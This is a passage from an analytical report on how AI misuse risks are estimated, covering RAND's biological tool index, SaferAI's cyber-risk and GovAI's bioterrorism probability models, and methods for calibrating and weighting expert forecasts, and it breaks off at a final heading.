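The index's most ambitious use is also untested. Its first recommendation was that developers and funders apply its scoring guides before they fund or build a tool. Hanke and colleagues pointed out that the guides were designed for finished tools and that nobody had yet explored how well they work on plans. Scoring a plan is plausible for a model built for one purpose, because its makers know what they want it to do, but for a general model of biology, reviewers would have to guess which abilities will emerge.

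Hanke and colleagues recommended that at least two people review each case independently, using standard criteria with worked examples. They also proposed an anonymous register of past decisions, which would let analysts measure inter-rater reliability and revise the criteria on which reviewers differ most. Validation studies could test whether a review is practical by taking the history of a real model and working out what a review would have changed, though reviewers would find it hard to ignore how the model turned out.

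Another gap concerns benefits. Zakaria recommended that future assessments include cost–benefit analysis and threat modelling. Hanke and colleagues would score benefits alongside risks, and ask whether safer approaches could achieve the same benefits and whether a model is likely to go beyond what existing open models can do. If five other tools offer the same capability, restricting one red tool takes it away from legitimate users, while an attacker can download another.

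### The cost of keeping the names secret

The index does not name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) thought the names were left out deliberately to limit an information hazard, and withheld the names of high-capability tools in their own work for the same reason.

There is good reason to keep the list of red tools secret. A would-be attacker could use it to decide where to start and save weeks of reading. Many of the tools are already public, so secrecy can't stop a specialist from finding them. But it does hide the experts' comparison of them, which is probably most useful to someone who could not have made it alone. Publishing the ratings could also raise the risk they are meant to measure, because a tool poses more of a threat once malicious people have heard of it.

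This secrecy makes the index harder for outsiders to build on. Manlangit and colleagues wanted to find out which laws cover protein-engineering tools, the category that by their account had the most tools in need of immediate action. Without the names, they had to build a substitute list from a database of 361 protein-engineering models. They could assign 103 of these to a country, including 42 to the United States and 11 to the United Kingdom. Their list left out some influential protein models that the database classed as general-purpose, and at least one that the database didn't include. They did this work at a weekend hackathon and acknowledged the list's limits, but even with more time they could not have found out how many of the 57 tools it contained.

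Wunder and colleagues could test how consistently people rate software flaws because anyone can look the flaws up, but nobody outside the team can run such a study on the index. A developer whose tool is rated red also can't point out a factual mistake unless the team tells them about the rating.

The team could check its ratings without publishing the tools' names. It could give a few vetted specialists the list of tools and the scoring guides but not its own ratings, have them rate the tools separately, and publish only the level of agreement. Two teams that each gave out 13 reds, 15 ambers and 29 of the lowest rating at random would agree on about 22 of the 57 tools. If the specialists and the team agreed on 46, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.69, which would be a respectable result, and publishing it would not help an attacker.

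The team could also publish the ratings for each tool under a code number, leaving out details that might identify it. Outsiders could then see how many tools would change colour if the combination rule were different, or if one capability rating moved by a single step. This would be riskier than publishing one kappa, because a reader who knows the field might recognise a tool from an unusual set of ratings.

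### The planned Observatory

The index describes the tools at one moment, and new ones appear all the time. RAND is therefore developing the Risk Index Observatory (RIO), which will assess tools continuously and provide early warnings. RAND plans to use automated web searches to find new tools and a language model to help with initial screening before experts review the results.

A public website will show summaries, while only trusted government audiences will have access to the detailed assessments. Those governments could check the ratings in ways the public can't, by having their own specialists rate the same tools or by using any intelligence they have about what malicious groups have tried to obtain. Even a short public statement of the results would be useful to everyone else.

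Regular updates would also let analysts test the ratings in new ways, if the Observatory keeps dated copies. Analysts could check whether tools rated as immature became easy to use when the raters expected, and how often a rating changes when the tool has not. Some of those changes will be legitimate, for instance when AI agents become able to run a tool that used to need an expert. Others may come from a new rater or a revised guide, so the Observatory would need to record the reason for each change.

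Developers will enter a model's characteristics and their release plans into RAND's planned calculator, then receive an estimate of the model's risk and pointers to voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not certify that a model is safe. Even so, a developer under pressure to publish could change the answers until the estimated risk falls, particularly if funders start asking for the estimate.

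The calculator could also undermine the secrecy of the index. If it follows the same rules and is open to anyone, outsiders could enter a well-known tool's published characteristics and estimate its colour. This would finally let researchers examine how the ratings respond to different inputs, but it could also help attackers find the red tools. RAND could limit access to verified developers, but it would then have to check the identities of people at universities and companies in dozens of countries.

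## Models that replace scores with probabilities

A red rating from RAND does not show a developer how likely their tool is to contribute to an attack or how much harm would follow. In 2025 two groups tried to estimate such figures. SaferAI, which researches AI risk management, modelled nine kinds of AI-aided cyber attack, and GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, modelled one kind of bioterrorism. Both groups broke a harm into parts, gave each part a probability or quantity and multiplied them, as the US government did with the event tree in its 2006 bioterrorism assessment. They also estimated how each number would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability.

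### From a test score to a loss in dollars

AI companies test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), pointed out that no cybersecurity benchmark links its scores to concrete threats, such as the threat that a model could help a professional hacker attack critical infrastructure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) set out a way to make that link.

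SaferAI first chooses attack scenarios that are realistic, have been common in the past and seem likely to get easier with AI. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. SaferAI then estimates four risk factors for each scenario: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. It calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances for each step of the attack.

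The next stage is a baseline, which assumes that attackers get no real help from AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, worked one out for ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals steal and lock a company's data and demand payment:

10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

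SaferAI took the inputs for its models from surveys, police cases and security companies' reports, and an expert reviewed each scenario's baseline. To test one reviewer, SaferAI falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but three is a small sample, and the reviewer might have missed subtler errors.

Because the result is in dollars, the researchers could also compare it with outside data. Their baseline implies that about 100 criminals collect $20 million a year in ransoms. They believe roughly 3,000 people work in the business. At the same average income, those people would collect $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that one analysis firm reported for 2024. The check is loose, because overestimating the number of attackers and underestimating their success rate would cancel out.

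Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real flaws that people had reported for rewards. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and chose a few from each list. For each chosen task, they asked experts what the risk factor would be if attackers had full access to an AI model and that task was the hardest it could solve. The answers give a value of the factor for each level of ability.

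Some of the links are weak. The researchers used Cybench for the size of a ransom, partly because it contains cryptography puzzles, but they acknowledged that neither benchmark is probably very relevant to ransoms.

This stage also involves adding ordinal ranks. The best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues came from an agent that had solved five of 47 tasks. They ranked those five tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 for difficulty, with 1 being the easiest. They added these ranks to get 113, then added ranks from 1 upwards, stopping before the total passed 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the model treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The agent had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. The researchers called the procedure imperfect.

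### Nine experts and 50 estimates each

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario, which had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so SaferAI asked each expert for 50 estimates per round. Between the two rounds, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) led a discussion. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. This took so much of the experts' time that SaferAI used a language model to produce the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

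The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't go above 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

Experts whose estimates are far from everyone else's have reason to be less sure of them, so Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on the questions where they were furthest from the group's average. The rank correlation averaged 0.38 across experts and ranged from 0.08, or almost no relationship, to 0.8. One expert also gave a figure for AI-aided attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI ability. These results don't show which experts' estimates were accurate.

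### How uncertainty multiplies along a chain

The width of the experts' ranges strongly affects the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst's best guesses are 20 criminal groups, five attempts each per year, a 10% chance of success per attempt and $2 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives expected damage of $20 million a year. Suppose also that each guess could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

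| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 6.7 | 20 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 1.7 | 5 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Damage per success | $0.67 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Product | $0.25 million | $20 million | $1.6 billion |

The last row overstates the uncertainty if the four errors are unrelated, because some estimates will probably be too high and others too low. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is a factor of nine either way, or $2.2 million to $180 million. If the errors have a common cause, the range widens towards the one in the table. For example, an analyst who overrates criminals in general will probably set all four factors too high.

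Uncertainty also raises the average loss, because a loss nine times the estimate is $160 million above it, while a loss one-ninth of the estimate is only about $18 million below it. Under the same assumptions, the average loss is $49 million, well over twice the product of the best guesses. If the analyst became more confident and narrowed every range to a factor of two, the average would fall to $29 million even if every best guess stayed the same.

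SaferAI handles this by simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Taking all the values in a run from the same expert preserves some of the shared error, since a pessimist's high guesses stay together. But the draws are otherwise independent, so the simulation leaves out some connections between factors. For example, Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper that more criminals would probably try an attack if it became more likely to succeed.

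For the ransomware scenario, 100,000 runs on the language model's estimates gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Commonest result | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves the hardest chosen tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million and the $102 million baseline are not directly comparable, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution, and the two kinds of estimate can differ widely. For an attack with late-2025 AI, multiplying the most likely values for every step gives a 3.7% chance of success, or 11% without the payment step, which the baseline calculation leaves out, while the most common result in the simulation was 1.6%.

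### What the nine models found

Comparing averages with averages, Murray and colleagues found that late-2025 AI raised the expected yearly loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs. AI that could solve the hardest tasks would raise the losses further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

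In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The researchers gave two reasons. The language model predicted that current AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, as in the invented example. So at least part of the apparent benefit comes from the shape of the ranges.

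Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact figures for decisions, and the AI they treated as "current" is now more than a year old. The simulation represents uncertainty about the average loss, not the chance of an exceptionally bad year. They expected this to understate the risk where a few enormous losses make up much of the total, and recommended modelling such losses separately.

### From a laboratory trial to deaths per year

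GovAI's model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses two hypothetical test results to estimate how much more likely AI would make an epidemic. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The model covers only attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation, and it counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people.

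Righetti multiplied six factors:

Deaths per year = people with the education and money × share who could succeed in a laboratory × share who would overcome the other obstacles × share who would try that year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

The evidence for the six is very uneven. Education statistics give a fair idea of how many people have the relevant degrees, and records of natural epidemics suggest how many people might die. Even the death estimates depend heavily on the rarest epidemics. Most of the sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowers that to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

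Where there was no direct record, Righetti used reference classes, which are groups of past events that seem comparable. To estimate how long a would-be attacker would keep trying, Righetti looked at past terrorist plots and, as a rough check, at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Righetti estimated that about a third of those willing to spend a month on an attack would continue for three months, and about one in twelve for a year, and then used these figures to help estimate the chance of success in a laboratory.

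Righetti also drew on interviews and a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, but rated the evidence as low for three of the six factors: laboratory success, the share who would try and the chance of an epidemic. Survey answers to a question behind the epidemic factor split into two camps, so their average would have been an answer that hardly anyone had given. Righetti therefore gave the survey little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with experts to reach an estimate of 20%.

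The main results, before any new safeguards, were as follows, with 90% ranges from 100,000 simulation runs in brackets.

| | Today | With the AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6% for the chance of an epidemic, and from 2,000 to 8,000 for deaths a year. The reviewers' estimates are fairly close to Righetti's, although they had seen Righetti's before giving their own.

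Righetti calls the deaths "expected", which normally means an average, but the central figure in the report's chart is the median. The ranges are so wide that, if the possible death tolls follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year today instead of 2,000.

The choice of estimate also affects whether the harm meets OpenAI's definition of severe, which the report gives as $100 billion. Righetti valued the 12,000 additional deaths at about $8.75 million each, or $105 billion a year. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 additional deaths, or about $53 billion.

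### How much comes from the capability test?

Righetti published the central value of every input, so anyone can redo the multiplication and change one assumption at a time. The middle column below changes only the graduates' success rate, which the imagined laboratory trial would measure. The last column includes all of Righetti's changes.

| Contribution to the yearly chance of an epidemic | Today | Trial result only | All changes |
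|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.03% | 0.34% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 0.47% | 1.14% |

The totals here use central values instead of a simulation, so they differ slightly from the published ones. The trial result alone would roughly triple the risk. The rest of the sevenfold increase depends on three further assumptions: AI would double the success rate of biologists with PhDs, it would raise everyone else's from 0.1% to 1%, and twice as many people outside the PhD group would try once their chances had improved. These assumptions are plausible, but a trial with science graduates would not test them.

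Redoing the calculation also reveals an error. Righetti's tables describe one row as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", and give 67% for biologists with PhDs and 26% for the others. The published results make sense only if these are the shares who would *not* be stopped. Readers can find such errors because the inputs are public, unlike those of RAND's index.

### Ask about the steps or about the total?

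When SaferAI presented its method on an online forum, one commenter doubted that its detail makes the final estimate more accurate, and suggested describing an AI model to the experts and asking them how much damage it would do in a year. Experts who answer that question can allow for things SaferAI's risk model leaves out. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals may join in, and if companies start to lose a lot of money, they will spend more on defence, which SaferAI's model holds constant.

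The authors replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and to agree on. They cited older research on elicitation that favoured breaking questions down, though they weren't sure it applied to their models. They also feared that experts asked for a total would each imagine a different attack. Breaking the estimate into steps shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to protect. But they conceded that combining the answers might lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions had gained.

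The commenter was unconvinced by the argument about agreement, because experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about how the steps fit together. Using only their answers about the steps hides that disagreement behind a structure the organisers chose. The methodology paper had described a related problem, that a detailed model can miss routes to success that an expert would allow for in a broader estimate.

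The commenter seems right about the total for now, and the researchers are right that a single total would be of little use to a company deciding which step to defend. The researchers want to collect and compare both kinds of estimate, but said they had lacked the time and money. A comparison for ransomware would be fairly practical. One group of experts could estimate next year's losses directly while another estimated the steps, and a year later the researchers could see which group came closer to the reported losses. Those reports would be incomplete, but that would affect both groups.

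### What probabilities repair

Every factor in these models has a unit, so they avoid multiplying ordinal ratings or giving very different risks the same score. They can also show how uncertain the estimates are. For example, Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help, 0.15% to 13%, covers four of the five likelihood categories in the UK's National Risk Register.

People can also notice when a numerical prediction turns out to be wrong. Murray and colleagues pointed out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, its makers have to re-examine it. The researchers hope to publish predictions before studies of AI's effect on cyber attacks begin, then compare them with the results. An epidemic with a yearly chance of around 1% may not occur for decades, so there may be no outcome to compare with a prediction until then.

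Neither model solves the problem that the National Academies found in the 2006 assessment, which is that attackers adapt to defences. Both depend on estimates of how many people will attempt an attack, and Righetti's is especially uncertain. Righetti estimates that 0.3 in a million laboratory biologists with PhDs would try to make a virus for an attack each year, or about one attempt every 22 years among 150,000 such people. An intelligence analyst can dispute that figure more easily than a score of 1 on a threat scale. The figure matters because if the true rate were one attempt every two years, the risk of an epidemic without any help from AI would already be higher than Righetti's central estimate of the risk with it.

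## Testing the experts who supply the ratings

Nearly every score or probability for the misuse of AI depends at some point on what experts believe, but few projects test whether the experts are right. Most rely on the experts' qualifications instead. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels in which experts ranked one another. The rankings matched the experts' years of experience and publication records, but not how accurate their answers were.

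### How Cooke's model scores an expert

In 1988 the risk researcher Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a test now called the classical model. Analysts ask each expert two kinds of question. Target questions concern the unknown quantities that the study is meant to estimate. Calibration questions come from the same field, but the analysts know the answers or will soon learn them, for instance from an official report due next month. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable for calibration because experts answer them no better than other people, and success on them doesn't predict success in the expert's own field.

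For each question, the expert gives three values that they judge the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

Suppose four experts each answer ten calibration questions about computer crime. The table shows how many of the ten true answers fall in each interval.

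| Expert | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sensible ranges | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B, ranges a little narrow | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| C, ranges much too narrow | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| D, estimates always too high | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |

To get the score, the analyst first measures how far the counts are from the expected shares:

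Mismatch = 2 × number of questions × sum of [share × ln(share ÷ expected share)]

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. For A, the mismatch is 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45)], or 0.89. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts read it from a standard statistical curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten questions, because the number of answers in each interval must be a whole number.

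An expert could do well on calibration alone by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information, which rises as the ranges get narrower. If the answer is a percentage, an expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 scores zero for information, because that is the same as saying every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. An expert who gives 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.22.

Each expert's weight is determined by the product of their calibration and information scores. If A, B, C and D have information scores of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1, their products are 0.415, 0.10, 0.003 and 0.003. C's information score is three times A's, but C gets less than 1% of the weight. The model also has a calibration cut-off, and experts who score below it get no weight. If that removes C and D, A gets 81% of the weight and B gets 19%. The panel's answer to each target question is the weighted average of the experts' probability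 distributions.

### Do the weights help?

Most experts do badly on calibration tests. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies on subjects including volcanoes, terrorism and human responses to bioterror agents. Only 133 of the 516 experts, or 26%, had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

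Weighting can make a large difference to the results of a panel like this. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, in which nine experts answered 13 calibration questions. Their scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. The model gave all the weight to two experts, and their combination scored 0.93, compared with 0.04 under equal weighting. But the analysts used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test them, which inflates the weighted combination's score.

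A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and others to check them. Ten questions can be split in 45 ways into eight for setting the weights and two for checking them. Cooke and colleagues tested all the possible splits in each study and averaged the results. Performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

This is good evidence for the method, but equal weights were better calibrated in this test, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights did better overall because they gave narrower ranges. The trade seems worthwhile for someone who needs a single best guess. The middle estimate from the performance-weighted distribution reduced prediction errors by 58%, and the one from the equally weighted distribution by 29%, compared with averaging the experts' middle estimates. Someone planning for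 a disaster has more reason to prefer equal weights, because the truth is more likely to fall outside a range that is too narrow.

Equal weighting would be easy to defend if the experts differed only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that every made-up expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Their conclusion that equal weighting rests on a false assumption goes too far, because equal weights may still be the safer choice when experts differ in lasting ways but ten questions are too few to show who is better.

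Ten calibration questions often appear to be too few. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give identical ranges for ten questions, but one also gets four middle estimates exactly right. Because the model counts a true answer that equals the middle estimate as below it, this expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83. In a real study of ice sheets with 16 calibration questions, seven experts each went from having no weight to having all of it, depending on which 13 questions Cooke and colleagues used to set the weights. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions for a typical workshop. When every expert is very badly calibrated, they consider equal weights much better than adjusting the model to keep unequal weights.

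Cooke co-authored most of this evidence about his own method. His calibration questions have answers that don't depend on him, though, whereas the makers of CVSS tested their own equation against their own opinions. The larger gap is that almost nobody has checked the experts' answers to the target questions. Researchers later obtained the true values in only two of the 45 studies from before 2007, and in none of the 33 later ones that Colson and Cooke analysed.

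Colson and Cooke also accept that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. Threat ratings have this problem, since a virologist who knows a great deal about how a virus spreads may know nothing about how many people would want to release one.

### A forecast that a test overtook

Righetti's bioterrorism model drew on a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked them for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

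The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The participants also considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated ability. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, five times the baseline, if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems with laboratory experiments. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round the restrictions and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders.

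Most participants expected AI to match the virologists on the test only after 2030, and they estimated that this would multiply the risk by five. The institute and its partner SecureBio then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the virologists by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most participants expected.

If the 1.5% was a good guide to what experts would think, later forecasts should have been much higher than 0.3%. Some months after o3's result, the institute surveyed 77 people about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median of 0.3% in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The question was slightly broader and the mix of people was different, so the surveys don't strictly contradict each other. But either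 the second group gave the test much less weight than the first, or many of them didn't know the result, or people are poor at predicting how they will react to news about AI.

### Who was too slow, and about what

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that underestimates were common.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
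|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
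| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd chose which forecasts to examine, including some of his own, so this is not a neutral sample. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Lifland and Kokotajlo overestimated progress. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

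The five forecasts in the table also partly test the same judgement. Todd explained that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI would last. Anyone who guessed that it wouldn't was likely to underestimate progress on most of the questions. Cooke's calibration score assumes that the questions are independent, but a panel that answered ten questions about AI test scores could fail all ten because of one mistake.

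Predictions about a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices showed the opposite error. The trial was the main subject of the survey of 77 people, in which Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
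| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages amount to about five people in the group without language models and four in the group with them, so chance had a large influence on the results. At 95% confidence, the true rates could have been as high as about 15% without language models and 13% with them. The overall forecast of 12% without them may therefore have been right, but the forecast of 27% with them was almost certainly too high. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, but the groups of forecasters were too small for the differences between them to be statistically significant.

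Forecasters underestimated how well AI would answer questions about laboratory work and overestimated how much it would help people do that work. An analyst who raised every expert's rating to correct for the underestimate would have made the forecasts of the trial worse. Superforecasters also seem to have done worst on AI progress and best on the trial. This supports Cooke's rule that calibration questions must come from the same field as the target questions, and "AI" may be too broad to count as one field.

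### A Delphi study with 272 experts

Cooke's model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. A Delphi study instead lets experts learn from one another. Each expert answers anonymously and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their answers in the next round. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a senior colleague. The rounds can also clear up misunderstandings, for instance when two experts disagree only because they read a definition differently.

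*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, from September to November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They mostly rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

The experts rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as an actor's exposure and sensitivity to a risk, which is closer to consequence than to how easily someone can attack or misuse a system. Users of AI and members of the public had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while companies that provide computing power and data mostly had medians of 2. The information, national security and finance sectors were rated the most vulnerable.

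Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of the experts chose the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 but only 14% of those in the "moderately vulnerable" middle of the scale. The researchers took this to mean that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The consensus rule probably explains part of the pattern. A median of 5 needs at least half of the experts to choose 5, which is close to the required 60%, while a median of 3 is possible even if only a few choose 3.

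The experts rated the severity of each risk by spreading 100 percentage points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These thresholds are far apart, since a million deaths equal a loss of nearly $9 trillion at the $8.75 million per death that Righetti used. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, the panel put the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21% for weapons and cyber attacks.

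Saeri and colleagues reported that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were. As in the survey that Righetti used, an average can hide such disagreement. They described the averages as a summary of belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and noted that their panelists were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts. People who volunteer for such a survey may also worry about AI more than other experts do.

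### Convergence without accuracy

Experts' estimates in a Delphi study often converge, but not necessarily on the truth. Suppose that the true probability of an event is 2%, and that five experts start with estimates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. They see that the median is 5%, and each moves halfway towards it. The new estimates are 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 12.5%. The spread has halved, but the median is still 5%, and the expert who started with the correct estimate of 2% has moved to 3.5%.

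If the expert at 2% had explained the reasons well, the others might have moved towards 2%. The rounds improve accuracy mainly when people respond to good arguments rather than to the majority's position. The final answers alone don't show which they responded to. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, so an unchanged answer could come from someone who had read the other side's reasons and rejected them, or from someone who had skipped the question.

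Parry and colleagues saw a similar convergence. Before the trial results came out, the middle half of their forecasters gave probabilities of a major outbreak from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results and one another's forecasts. The range was much narrower, and the median had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial results were a good reason to revise their forecasts, but because they saw one another's forecasts too, nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from each.

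### Fifty years without a catastrophe

As with the ranking of AI tools, waiting would do little to show which forecasters are right. The probability of fifty years without a catastrophe is 95.1% if the yearly chance of one is 1 in 1,000, and 99.5% if it is 1 in 10,000. Someone who initially considered the two yearly chances equally likely should be only 51% confident in the lower one after fifty years without a catastrophe.

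A single catastrophe, which could happen on any day, would be far more informative. It would multiply the odds of the higher figure relative to the lower one by ten, and it would take about 2,600 years without one to shift the odds as far the other way.

A decade without an outbreak would do little to settle even the wide disagreement among Parry and colleagues' forecasters. Those who put the yearly risk at 1% should expect such a decade about 90% of the time, and those who put it at 0.005% should expect one 99.95% of the time. Experts seem to agree more where history offers some guidance. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than experts did. The two groups were closest on natural pathogens, with medians of 1% and 0.85%.

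An expert who is well calibrated on ordinary questions may still be unable to tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from a chance of 1 in 10,000. Cooke's model tests whether the truth falls below an expert's 5% value or above the 95% value about as often as it should. Asking for a 99.9% value as well wouldn't test judgement of rarer events, because the truth should exceed a well-calibrated expert's 99.9% value once in a thousand questions on average, and panels usually answer about ten.

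### What can be tested instead

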